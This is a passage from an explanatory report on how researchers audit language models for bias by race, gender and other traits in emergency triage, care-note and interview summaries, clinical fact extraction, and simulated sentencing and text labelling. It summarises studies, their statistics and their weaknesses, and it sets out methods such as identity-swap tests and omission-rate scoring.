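Newer models that reason at length before answering did no better. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The models generated 36,000 cases across 18 conditions, and the researchers compared the patients with US disease statistics. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's cases and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 15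 points in GPT-4's. Both newer models also overrepresented whichever sex was more common among real patients. In a small sample, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included justifications like "more prevalent in" but no actual rates.

These models' estimates of base rates may be more accurate than their invented patients suggest. If 55% of people with a disease are Black and a model always describes the most typical patient, every patient it invents will be Black, even if its estimate of the base rate is correct. Docking and colleagues raise this possibility and call for research on whether such stereotypes affect clinical decisions. Invented patients can still do harm directly, for instance if a medical school teaches from hundreds of cases in which every sarcoidosis patient is Black.

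It can also spoil an audit that relies on synthetic records. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four models simulate 28,800 psychiatric patients. Over 97% of the cases with raised symptoms satisfied a basic diagnostic rule, yet the patients as a group matched no real population. An expert reading such records one at a time would probably approve them.

Models also follow stereotypes when they guess a patient's missing sex. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, four models had to guess the sex of patients in cases where it was medically irrelevant. They labelled every cardiology patient male and every psychiatry patient female. When the researchers let the models decline, one always did and the others did in 58% to 84% of cases. The study also compared the five most likely diagnoses for male and female versions of each case, and at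 least one diagnosis differed in 58% to 78% of comparisons. Some of these differences are probably ordinary variation between reruns.

### One stigmatising detail

Most of these tests show that a recommendation changed, but not which version was right. Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center addressed this by using real emergency records with known outcomes. Their paper, *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. Alexander (2026) reports the method and results in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*.

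The researchers took records from two US academic hospitals and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later got worse. They asked several models which patient to see first. With neutral clinical information, the models picked the patient who later got worse at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who got worse and looked for cases where the model switched to the other patient. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons.

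Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and dataset, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The rate of harmful switches was 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points higher with stigmatising phrases than with neutral phrases for a similar idea, such as "an established patient with multiple chronic conditions".

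These figures measure only the harm. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients with the same vital signs, a model that takes this into account might choose correctly more often overall, even though it fails the frequent visitors who do deteriorate. Researchers could also add the detail to the other patient's record and measure the net change in accuracy. The effect of wording is harder to defend, although the two phrases don't mean exactly the same thing, since having several chronic conditions is itself a reason for concern.

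Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful switches. This null result is important because it comes from real records and outcomes. Race may still have had an effect, because the measure would miss a model that moved Black patients up the queue, as some models do.

### Teams of models

Some clinical systems use several copies of a model, called agents, which answer separately, read one another's answers and then agree on a decision. The hope is that their errors will cancel out. Suppose agent i's answer is the right one plus a bias b that all the agents share and a random error eᵢ of its own. The average of n answers is then:

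right answer + b + (e₁ + … + eₙ) ÷ n

Adding agents shrinks the last term but leaves b unchanged.

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this with 120 cases built from real emergency records. Teams of five agents received versions of each case that differed only in the patient's stated race. The agents first answered alone, then debated for two rounds and passed their answers to a final step that chose the team's decision. The study used five model families and four ways of connecting the agents: every agent read all the others, each agent read only its neighbours in a ring, the agents formed a chain, or a central agent handled all the communication.

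Before the debate, changing the patient's race from White to Black altered the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, depending on the model. Most changes gave the Black patient the more urgent level, by 80 to 25 for Qwen3 and 99 to 11 for Llama. After the debate, all 20 combinations of model and arrangement still favoured the Black patient. The gap favoured the Black patient in 57 of the 60 runs and was zero in the other three.

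The average gap was small, about 0.044 of a level, or roughly the same as moving one Black patient in 23 up by one level. On their own, the agents missed the level nurses had recorded by an average of 0.7 to 1.0 levels, so general inaccuracy is a much bigger problem in these models than the racial gap.

Wang and colleagues also argue that every model has at least one arrangement that amplifies its bias. Their figures support this much less strongly than the finding that discussion doesn't remove a shared bias. The gap grew during discussion in 12 of the 20 combinations, shrank in seven and stayed the same in one, and the average gap was 0.044 both before and after. The arrangement can't affect answers that agents give before they communicate, yet Mistral's gap at that stage ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across its four sets of runs. Chance may therefore explain much of the apparent difference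 between arrangements.

In one case, three of the five agents rated the Black patient a full level more urgent than the White patient. The other two gave both patients the same level, then joined the majority after reading its answers. No agent saw both versions of the case, so none could notice the difference. The researchers also had two of the models write explanations, and none of the 1,983 from cases where the final decisions differed mentioned race. Removing race from the material that reached the final step did not help, because the earlier agents' triage levels and test orders already reflected it. An auditor therefore has to run the whole system on each version and compare the final decisions.

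It is unclear whom this bias harms. The teams tended to rate patients as less urgent than nurses had, so rating Black patients as more urgent usually brought their ratings slightly closer to the nurses'. Wang and colleagues reply that care should not depend on a label, and that rating one group as more urgent takes up emergency staff's time and can lead to unnecessary tests. Both points can be true, because a White patient whose urgency the model underrates is worse off than an otherwise identical Black patient, even if the Black patient's rating is more accurate.

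The final decisions showed no gap by sex. In the arrangement with a central agent, imaging recommendations shifted towards men in the first round of debate in all ten cases where the gap changed, but this shift had disappeared by the final decision.

### How clinicians compare

Clinicians treat groups unequally too. *EQUITRIAGE* reviews research in which emergency staff gave Black patients less urgent triage levels and longer waits than White patients in matched cases. Women under 50 in hospital with a heart attack died there more than twice as often as men of the same age, although biology and late arrival may explain part of that difference. Wong's models repeated a familiar pattern of giving women's symptoms less urgent attention. The teams that rated Black patients as more urgent did the opposite of those emergency staff. Models evidently don't just copy clinicians' habits, perhaps because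 their developers trained them to avoid disadvantaging minorities, though none of these studies tested that explanation.

Few studies give the same altered cases to both models and doctors. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and ten physicians this way. The study swapped or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the patient's description in a more emotional or more hesitant tone. Models and physicians judged whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. Three physicians read each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The study counted the physicians' majority view of the original case as the correct answer.

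On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with that view 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. With the emotional rewrite, GPT-4o's score fell by 10 points. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Tone generally affected GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen more than gender did, but sensitivity to tone could still disadvantage a group whose members tend to describe symptoms in a certain way.

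A rewrite might have changed the medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across the four kinds of edit and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the physicians gained 0.8. The comparison is biased in the physicians' favor because the researchers chose the cases for the stability of the physicians' answers, but it does show that some models change their advice when most doctors would not. MedGemma lost only 1.3 points, but it was the least accurate model before the edits.

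### Which models the researchers tested

Most of this evidence comes from small, cheap or older models. Gourabathina and colleagues used GPT-4o and four open models, and Lee and colleagues ran their bias tests on models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. Wang and colleagues ran open models on their own computers to protect patient data. Wong chose cheaper, faster models because developers are more likely to build them into symptom checkers. None of the four studies tested the strongest systems available in December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

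More capable models haven't reliably been less biased so far. The reasoning models stereotyped patients more than GPT-4 did, and Wong's 2026 models produced one of the widest gaps by sex in this research. Better medical reasoning might well fix the headache case, since a model that gives enough weight to the danger of IIH should recommend sending the young woman to hospital. But hospitals may keep using a small model for years because it is cheap or runs on their own machines, so results for such models stay relevant after stronger ones appear.

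Very little evidence shows what happens to actual patients. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage published up to the end of 2025. The findings on equity were projections based on assumptions, and none came from observing how different groups of patients fared.

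## Testing summaries and extracted facts

Many models that read records only summarise a file or extract facts from it, and a person then makes the decision using what the model selected. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still be unfair if it leaves out, softens or slants the facts about one group.

Suppose the hotel cleaner's file records a numb left leg, a scan showing a trapped nerve, and two missed physiotherapy appointments. One accurate summary might read "Scan confirms a trapped nerve, with numbness in the left leg," and another "Reports some leg numbness and missed two physiotherapy appointments." An examiner who read only the second could easily doubt her claim. If a model tends to write the first kind for men and the second for women, checking each sentence against the file will not reveal this difference.

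Inclusion bias means that summaries for different groups contain different information, such as when only the men's summaries include a scan. Linguistic bias means that summaries give the same information in different words, such as "cannot walk unaided" for one group and "has some mobility needs" for another. Both are representational harms, and either can lead to allocational harm if a decision depends on the missing or softened fact.

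### Care notes about men and women

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested for both kinds of bias using real records from a London council. Social workers there wrote short descriptions of older people's care needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman kept descriptions of 200 to 500 words and removed those that would describe a different situation if the person's sex changed, such as any that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. Rickman then used Meta's Llama 3 to correct the spelling and write a gender-swapped version of each description. A software check kept only pairs with the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, which left 617 pairs.

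Two 2024 models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, summarised the notes, as did two 2019 models included for comparison, Meta's BART and Google's T5. Each model summarised both versions of all 617 notes at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Rickman compared the summaries' sentiment (how positive or negative the wording was) and how often they used individual words and terms from four themes.

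Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of these measures, while Gemma showed the most. The table gives the total number of terms from each theme in the two newer models' summaries.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
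| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women, although the notes about both contained the same terms. The gap in physical health is small, averaging roughly one term in every five or six summaries. But a single omission can matter a great deal, as these excerpts from Gemma's summaries of matched notes suggest.

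| Summary of the man's note | Summary of the woman's note |
|---|---|
| "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "unable to access the community" | "able to manage her daily activities" |
| "a disabled individual" | "a wheelchair user" |

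Rickman chose these pairs as illustrations, but the same pattern appears in the word counts. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times against 105, and "disabled" 18 times against once. It used "despite" more for women, 753 times against 478, often to say that a woman was coping despite her impairments. The largest difference was for "text", which appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document instead of the person.

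If a diagnosis appears only in the man's summary, the model could have left it out of the woman's or made it up in the man's. Rickman searched every summary for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, where a model had added a term that wasn't in the original. The differences therefore came mainly from Gemma leaving out women's health problems.

The older models showed some inclusion bias too. BART ended one woman's summary with a sentence about her "unwise decisions" but included no such sentence in the man's. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could influence a care professional.

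The theme tests treat each word as independent, but every note produced six summaries that probably repeat many of the same terms, so the tests' p-values are likely too small. For individual words, Rickman also required a significant result from a regression that accounted for which note each summary came from. Repeating the analysis on about 400 synthetic notes gave similar results for both Gemma and Llama 3. Nobody has measured whether care managers who read Gemma's summaries would give women less care.

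These are small models from 2024, and the results may not hold for current ones. They also may not hold for the same model on other documents. Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia text.

### When the scoring tool is biased

Rickman measured sentiment with other language models, which can be biased themselves. Before scoring any summaries, he tested three sentiment scorers on the original notes and their gender-swapped copies. One, built on the DistilBERT model, gave significantly different scores to notes that differed only in gender. Rickman dropped it because its bias would have looked like bias in the summaries. The other two, Regard and SiEBERT, passed the test.

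The scores from Regard and SiEBERT were barely correlated (0.09), and one scorer rated longer summaries as more positive while the other rated them as more negative. But both rated Gemma's summaries as more positive about women, by 0.007 on Regard's scale of 0 to 1 and by 0.042 on SiEBERT's. SiEBERT rates each sentence as positive or negative, so its gap means about four more positive sentences in every hundred.

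Gemma's summaries about women probably had higher sentiment scores because they mentioned less illness. A council gives out care according to need, so these summaries could lead to women getting less care. An auditor who assumed that positive wording helps people would wrongly conclude that Gemma favoured women. Sentiment scores are useful for finding summaries that differ, but someone has to read those summaries to learn which group the difference harms.

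### Life stories and refugee claims

Interviews are harder to summarise fairly than care notes, since how a person describes an event can matter as much as the event. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open models summarise 154 life-story interviews with Black and white Americans and list each person's core values. The researchers measured how far each summary departed from its interview, then repeated the task with a sentence in the prompt giving the person's race and gender.

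Adding that sentence changed the values the models listed. All three listed self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men. One, Llama-3.1-8B, listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Since the interview stayed the same, the label probably caused these changes. However, the team tested many values, so some results may be due to chance. Subbiah and colleagues describe many of the shifts as small.

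Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries for accuracy on a four-point scale. For all three models, they gave summaries of women's interviews higher average scores than summaries of men's, for example 3.54 against 2.71 for Llama-3.1-8B. The results by race were mixed. Eight people are too few to settle either question, but the researchers did find summaries that distorted what people had said. One man had described early success at school and then an addiction connected to his family, but the summary reduced his whole life to addiction. Another summary turned a Black interviewee's account of having few positive experiences with white people into "hatred for white people".

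The models also tended to omit painful events. They left out one brother's death and one woman's detailed account of being molested as a child. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have caused the second omission. Similar omissions could do serious damage in summaries of asylum interviews, where sexual violence may be the main ground for a claim. Officials who use a summary tool, as some in Britain have, might never learn of the violence.

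*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes an audit that includes refugee claims. A model receives a case file and writes a one-paragraph summary for the official who will decide the claim. The evidence is deliberately ambiguous, and a single phrase identifies the claimant as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. Mohammad and Sheikh describe the numerical results in their draft as placeholders, so the audit has no findings yet.

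The design has two weaknesses. First, religion, like nationality, can affect how much danger a claimant faces, so fair summaries of paired files might differ. Second, the main measure is the average absolute difference between paired scores, which random variation alone can make large. If reruns of a summary vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, two single runs on identical files will differ by about 11 points on average. The audit also records the signed difference, which, like the net gap between swapped letters, is a better measure of bias.

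### Stigmatising words

Stigmatising language blames or discredits a patient, as when a doctor calls someone who gives an unclear account a "poor historian". Models can copy such language from a record or add it themselves. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) reports on an August 2026 preprint of the same title by Yang, Gu and colleagues. They ran 107 models on 35 tasks based on real clinical data, and searched the models' written reasoning for judgmental or stereotyping terms using software that a psychiatrist had validated.

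Such terms appeared in 84% of the 3,745 combinations of model and task, usually at low rates. The average rate was 2.35% for models designed to reason at length and 1.70% for the others. In about 20% of combinations, the model amplified the bias in the original notes. Changing the prompt reduced the rate by up to 92%.

Models that used more stigmatising language were also less accurate (a correlation of −0.304). Weaker models might do worse on both, so the correlation doesn't establish Yesil Science's claim that the bias directly reduces accuracy. The reported figures also aren't broken down by patient group, so they can't show whether the models use such language more often about some groups than others.

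Clinicians may add more stigmatising language than models do. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied tools at a Californian health system that draft notes from recordings of visits. It compared 66,297 sections of AI drafts with the versions that clinicians signed, checking both for 251 stigmatising terms. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the signed ones.

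The list is crude. Its most frequent match, "control", made up a third of all matches in the drafts, yet it is harmless in a phrase like "blood pressure under control". This doesn't explain the increase, because total matches rose by 16% after editing, and by 29% if "control" is left out. The words clinicians added most often included "states", "apparently" and "declined". The first two can suggest doubt about what a patient said, as "claims" does in the cleaner's file. Zhou and colleagues did not compare patient groups, but they cite earlier research in which notes about some minority patients contained more negative language and fewer words expressing trust.

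Stigmatising words in a note can affect any model that reads it later. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested nine models on cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia and found that a single stigmatising sentence could change their treatment decisions.

A language model used instead of a word list to find stigmatising language can also make errors. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026) reports that models most often went wrong on long, clinically dense notes, where they flagged neutral descriptions of complex illness as judgmental. If one group is sicker and has longer notes, a model could report more stigma for that group even where there is none. An auditor should therefore have people check a sample of the model's results from each group.

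### Errors in extracted facts

Extraction matters because much of a hospital's information about its patients appears only in free text. *Improving Social Determinants of Health Documentation in French EHRs* (2025) trained a model to find 13 kinds of social circumstance, such as housing, in French clinical notes. Among patients with relevant information, 95.8% were identified from the notes, but only 2.8% from the diagnostic codes in their records. If a model misses these facts more often for one group, that group may lose help that the hospital offers to patients with unstable housing or no income.

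Extracted facts can be counted, so the usual error rates apply. The auditor has experts mark each fact in a sample of notes, then calculates the true positive rate and positive predictive value for each group and each kind of fact. Combining all facts into one score could hide the fact that a model finds diabetes equally well for everyone but misses homelessness among women. Recording the type of error also helps. A model may miss a fact, invent one, assign a mother's diabetes to her daughter, or record "denies drug use" as drug use.

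A gap can arise even if the model ignores identity. For example, notes about homeless men may usually say "homeless", while notes about homeless women more often say something like "staying on a friend's sofa".

| How the note describes homelessness | Men's notes | Women's notes | Share the model finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 80% | 40% | 95% |
| Indirectly | 20% | 60% | 60% |

The model's true positive rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% for men, but 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74% for women. An identity-swap test would miss this gap because changing the gender in a note leaves the mention of the friend's sofa in place. Comparing error rates for men and women on real records reveals the gap, and calculating those rates separately for direct and indirect mentions shows the cause.

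False entries can also be more common for some groups than for others. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) examines shortcut learning in this kind of extraction. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a clue that often accompanies a fact rather than on evidence of the fact. For instance, a model might record drug use because a note mentions smoking. A group with more smokers would then have more false records of drug use, which could make doctors reluctant to treat pain in patients from that group.

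*SocialLM* (2025) compared, by patient race, how well language models identified social signals such as hurry, irritation and dominance in conversations between patients and clinicians, rather than in notes. The models generally performed adequately for both White and non-White patients, but they detected empathy better in non-White patients, by an average of 0.11 on the study's score, even where the correct labels were similarly distributed in the two groups.

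The study also compared how often the models reported each signal. FLAN-T5 and Gemma showed no evidence of disparate impact, while Llama showed disparities on six signals, including clinicians' hurry and irritation. Clinicians may really be more hurried with non-White patients, which makes those six disparities hard to interpret, so the comparison of accuracy is more informative.

### Scoring omissions by group

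For summaries, the equivalent of a missed fact is an omission. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, define the omission rate as:

omission rate = 1 − (reference facts that the summary keeps ÷ all reference facts)

They applied this to summaries of medical research, using mentions of the participants' ages as the facts. The Longformer model kept 91% of these mentions for studies of children and 95% for studies of older adults, but only 45% for studies of other adults. Each group had only about 15 research reviews, so the exact figures are uncertain. Telling the models which age group the studies covered did not reliably help. For adults, it raised GPT-4.1 Nano's omission rate from 19% to 38%.

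The reference facts in that study came from the published abstract of each review. For patient and legal records, the full source record is a better reference, because an existing summary may already omit things about some groups. An auditor could score omissions against the source like this:

1. Draw records at random from each group. Where the group is irrelevant to the decision, also make identity-swapped copies.
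2. Before generating any summaries, have experts list the facts in each record that matter to the decision. Give decisive facts more weight, such as 3 for a scan that confirms the injury and 1 for a routine appointment.
3. Generate several summaries of each record, using the office's own prompt, settings and length limit.
4. Remove names and pronouns from the summaries, then have raters mark each listed fact as kept, softened, distorted or missing. Have a second rater repeat a sample.
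5. Divide the weight of the missing facts by the weight of all the listed facts. If a record has two decisive facts and four routine ones, the total weight is 10, so dropping one decisive fact gives an omission rate of 30% and dropping one routine fact gives 10%. Report softened and distorted facts separately.
6. Count statements that the record doesn't support, because a model could keep every fact and still invent damaging ones.
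7. Compare the swapped copies to see whether the model responds to identity, and the real records to see which groups lose more information for any reason. Length is a common reason. If a summary has room for 12 facts, it omits 20% of a record with 15 and 60% of a record with 30, so a fixed limit is hardest on people with complicated histories.
8. Calculate the margin of error by resampling whole records instead of single facts or summaries.
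9. Read the summaries with the most serious omissions in each group, including groups whose average looks good.

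## Testing models on legal text

In the largest fairness tests in law, models act as judges, a job that courts rarely give them. Researchers have less often studied models that label what people wrote or said, and they have hardly studied models that find documents for lawsuits, although lawyers have used AI for that task for more than a decade.

### Sentencing the same case many times

US federal judges disagree about using AI even as an aid. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that one in three respondents to the survey by Jaitley and colleagues permitted or encouraged its use in their chambers, while 20% formally prohibited it. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an appellate judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. A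 model used this way can influence a ruling even though the judge makes the decision, so it matters which facts about a person change the model's answer.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, built a large identity-swap test called JudiFair. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and chose 65 attributes that should not affect sentencing, with 161 possible values in total. Defendant's gender, for instance, can be male, female or non-binary. The team replaced the words that state each attribute with each possible value in turn, and gave every version to the model separately. This produced 177,100 versions, one for each combination of judgment and value.

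Of the 65 attributes, 25 concern the crime and the people involved in it, such as the defendant's ethnicity or the victim's age. The other 40 concern the procedure, such as the judge's gender, the level of the court, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Judgments seldom record some of these facts, including anyone's sexual orientation, so the researchers had to add them. They also removed cases in which Chinese law makes an attribute relevant. A defendant's occupation, for example, can matter in a bribery case.

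Hu and colleagues told each model that it was a judge proficient in Chinese law and asked it for a sentence in a fixed format. They tested 16 models, 15 of them at a temperature of zero for the main analysis, and calculated three measures.

*Inconsistency* is the share of judgments in which the sentence changes when an attribute changes, averaged over the attributes:

inconsistency = Σ(w × p) ÷ Σw

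Here p is that share for one attribute, and w is the number of usable judgments for it.

To measure *bias*, the researchers fitted this regression for each attribute:

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + α × changed + β(judgment) + ε

The sentence is measured in months. "Changed" is 1 for the altered version, such as one with a female defendant, and 0 for the reference version, such as one with a male defendant. An attribute with several values has one such term for each value other than the reference. The fixed effect, β, is a separate constant for each judgment that accounts for everything its versions share, including the crime and the harm done, so α measures only the average effect of the change. The error term, ε, is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

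Because of the logarithm, α is roughly a percentage difference in sentence length. If a model sentences a man to 40 months and a woman to 42 for the same theft, and a man to 100 months and a woman to 105 for the same robbery, α is about 0.05, or 5%, even though the robbery sentences are much longer.

*Imbalanced inaccuracy* means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. The regression is similar, but the outcome is the absolute difference between the model's sentence and the judge's. If judges gave everyone 150 months and a model gave men 100 and women 200, the model would be heavily biased but equally inaccurate for both. Northpointe used a related idea, accuracy equity, to defend COMPAS. Because the reference answers are past sentences, a model can score worse on this measure for avoiding the judges' bias.

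Testing so many attributes is bound to produce false alarms. Each attribute has one reference value, which leaves 161 − 65 = 96 comparisons. At a 10% significance level, chance alone would make about ten of them significant. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated the probability of finding k or more significant results by chance:

P(K ≥ k) = Σ, from i = k to 96, of C(96, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(96 − i)

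C(96, i) is the number of ways to choose i comparisons out of 96. An unbiased model would produce 12 or more significant results about a quarter of the time, and 19 or more less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is not entirely true because values of the same attribute share a reference version, but most of the models had far more than ten significant results.

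### What changed the sentences

At temperature zero, changing an attribute altered the sentence in 7.5% of judgments for the most consistent model and 59% for the least consistent, with a median of 17%. These figures include changes that would occur if identical text were rerun, so part of the variation is random.

Fourteen of the 15 models had between 19 and 39 significant comparisons, too many to attribute to chance. The exception, LFM 40B, had 12. Hu and colleagues also found imbalanced inaccuracy in 14 of the 15 models. The table shows their estimates for four of the models, converted to percentages.

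| Model | Woman instead of man | Ethnic minority instead of Han | Penniless instead of having a million in savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | 3% shorter | 2% longer | 5% shorter |
| GLM 4 Flash | 6% longer | 9% shorter | 11% shorter |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% longer | 10% shorter | no significant effect |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11% longer | 12% shorter | 5% shorter |

Hu and colleagues write that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real judges, and that where a defendant's gender mattered, models were generally more lenient to women. But three of these four models were harsher to women. An office therefore can't predict the direction of a model's bias from what it knows about judges or from tests of another model.

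Attributes of people produced more bias than other attributes, and procedural facts produced slightly more than facts about the crime. GLM 4 gave sentences about 7% longer in a high court than in a primary court. Higher courts hear more serious cases, so the model may have inferred a more serious crime from the court, even though the facts of the crime were the same. GLM 4 also gave 7% longer sentences when the judge was penniless, which is harder to explain.

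These biases are small compared with the models' general inaccuracy. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months on average, with an average error of 219%. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so the models must often have been far too harsh. They are too inaccurate for any court to responsibly use them to set sentences, even without the bias.

More accurate models tended to have more biased attributes. Phi 4, whose average error was 48 months, had 39 significant comparisons, while LFM 40B, the least accurate model with an average error of 111 months, had 12. Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn judges' biases along with their sentencing habits. The pattern may also have a statistical cause, because LFM 40B was the most erratic model, and when sentences vary that much, a real bias of 5% is unlikely to reach significance. Counting significant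 results therefore makes erratic models look less biased than they are. The pattern also depends heavily on these two models and is weak among the other 13.

The same problem affects the results at a temperature of 1, which made the models much less consistent and reduced the number of significant biases. Sentencing defendants partly at random does not help them, and the researchers warn that the randomness may only be hiding the bias.

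Newer models were not significantly fairer than older ones. Larger models were not less biased either, and Chinese and American models did about equally well. However, most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering. Some, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, are now old. One reasoning model from DeepSeek showed no clear improvement. These results are a good reason not to assume that an upgrade will remove bias, but they are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

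*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), a survey of legal benchmarks, points out that JudiFair covers only Chinese law. Sentencing rules differ so much between countries that the percentages are unlikely to hold elsewhere. Some of the edits also mention facts that a real judgment would not, such as the judge being bisexual, and a model may give weight to such a fact simply because it was included.

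Earlier researchers tested models that classify legal documents rather than pass sentence. FairLex, a 2022 benchmark by Chalkidis and colleagues, compares how well models handle cases from different groups and includes judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. El Kacemi and colleagues used cases from the same court, and their work shows how hard it can be to define the groups. They sorted cases by whether the text contained gender words such as "she" or "man", so they were comparing cases that mention gender with cases that don't. One group had 931 cases and the other had 69. Because of a short input limit, their model also read only the beginning and end of most judgments, which would disadvantage any group whose important facts tend to come in the middle.

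### Models and human judges

Many people hope that models will be more even-handed than judges, who can be influenced by things irrelevant to a case. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) cites research finding that granting one asylum claim made judges less likely to grant the next, and that hotter weather reduced favourable decisions. If a model reads each file in a fresh session, the previous case cannot affect the next one. An auditor can also run the same file a hundred times with one fact changed, which is impossible with a judge.

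In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in much the same way in an earlier run of the experiment, while professional judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, but failed.

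Whether this makes the model fairer depends on the source of the sympathy. A judge who feels more sympathy for defendants who share the judge's background is biased, and a model unaffected by such sympathy would be fairer. But sympathy can also lead a judge to notice that a rule is producing an unjust result.

Liu compared five models with figures from earlier studies of people. The models answered short invented cases in which one detail changed.

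| Detail changed | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| A prestigious company discriminates, instead of an ordinary one | Damages 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3.0 times as high |
| A doctor embezzles, instead of a receptionist | Sentence 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| An expert witness comes from a state university, instead of an Ivy League one | Death sentence 1.5 points more likely on a 10-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 points more likely |
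| Someone breaks a student's iPad | Student's character rated 0.5 points higher on a 9-point scale | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |

Prestige mostly influenced the models less than it influenced people, but most of the models favoured victims more than people did. The comparison is rough because Liu averaged ten answers to each prompt, some models refused some of the questions, and the human figures come from different cases. The models were also erratic, with Gemini 2.5 Flash's damages awards ranging from $20 million to $325 million.

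A model can also turn a mild human preference into a nearly fixed rule. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between pairs of invented immigrants 10,000 times, and compared the choices with those of survey respondents who had played US immigration officers. The respondents were 28.7% less likely to choose someone who had once entered the country without authorisation. GPT-4 rejected almost all such applicants. These models are out of date and the respondents were not real officers, but the risk remains for tools that help to decide asylum claims. People who flee persecution often cannot get a visa first, so such a rule would harm them most.

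None of these comparisons with judges or jurors varied a party's race or gender, so they can't show whether a model would treat Black and white defendants more equally than judges do. JudiFair did vary such attributes, but its only human benchmark was the sentence each judge gave, which doesn't show what that judge would have done if the defendant had been of a different race or gender.

Scale is another reason for doubt. A biased judge affects the people in one courtroom, and other judges may have the opposite bias. If a whole court system used one model, everyone in the disadvantaged group would face the same bias, and an appeal might not correct it if the appeal judge used the same model.

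### Labelling what people say

In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues showed that dialect alone could affect a model's verdict. They gave language models a short text by a hypothetical defendant, written in African American English (AAE) or standard English, with no facts about the crime. The models convicted the AAE speakers more often, and in murder cases they more often sentenced them to death rather than life imprisonment. The experiment doesn't resemble a real trial, but it clearly demonstrates prejudice, since nothing in the texts bore on guilt.

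A more realistic use is to have a model label hundreds of statements or messages for a person to read. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 more recent models on this task, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The texts were 15 personal introductions and 20 messages, none of them legal documents, each written in both AAE and standard English with the same content. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text, and Törnberg repeated every question 50 times.

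| Label | Change in "yes" answers for AAE, in percentage points | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
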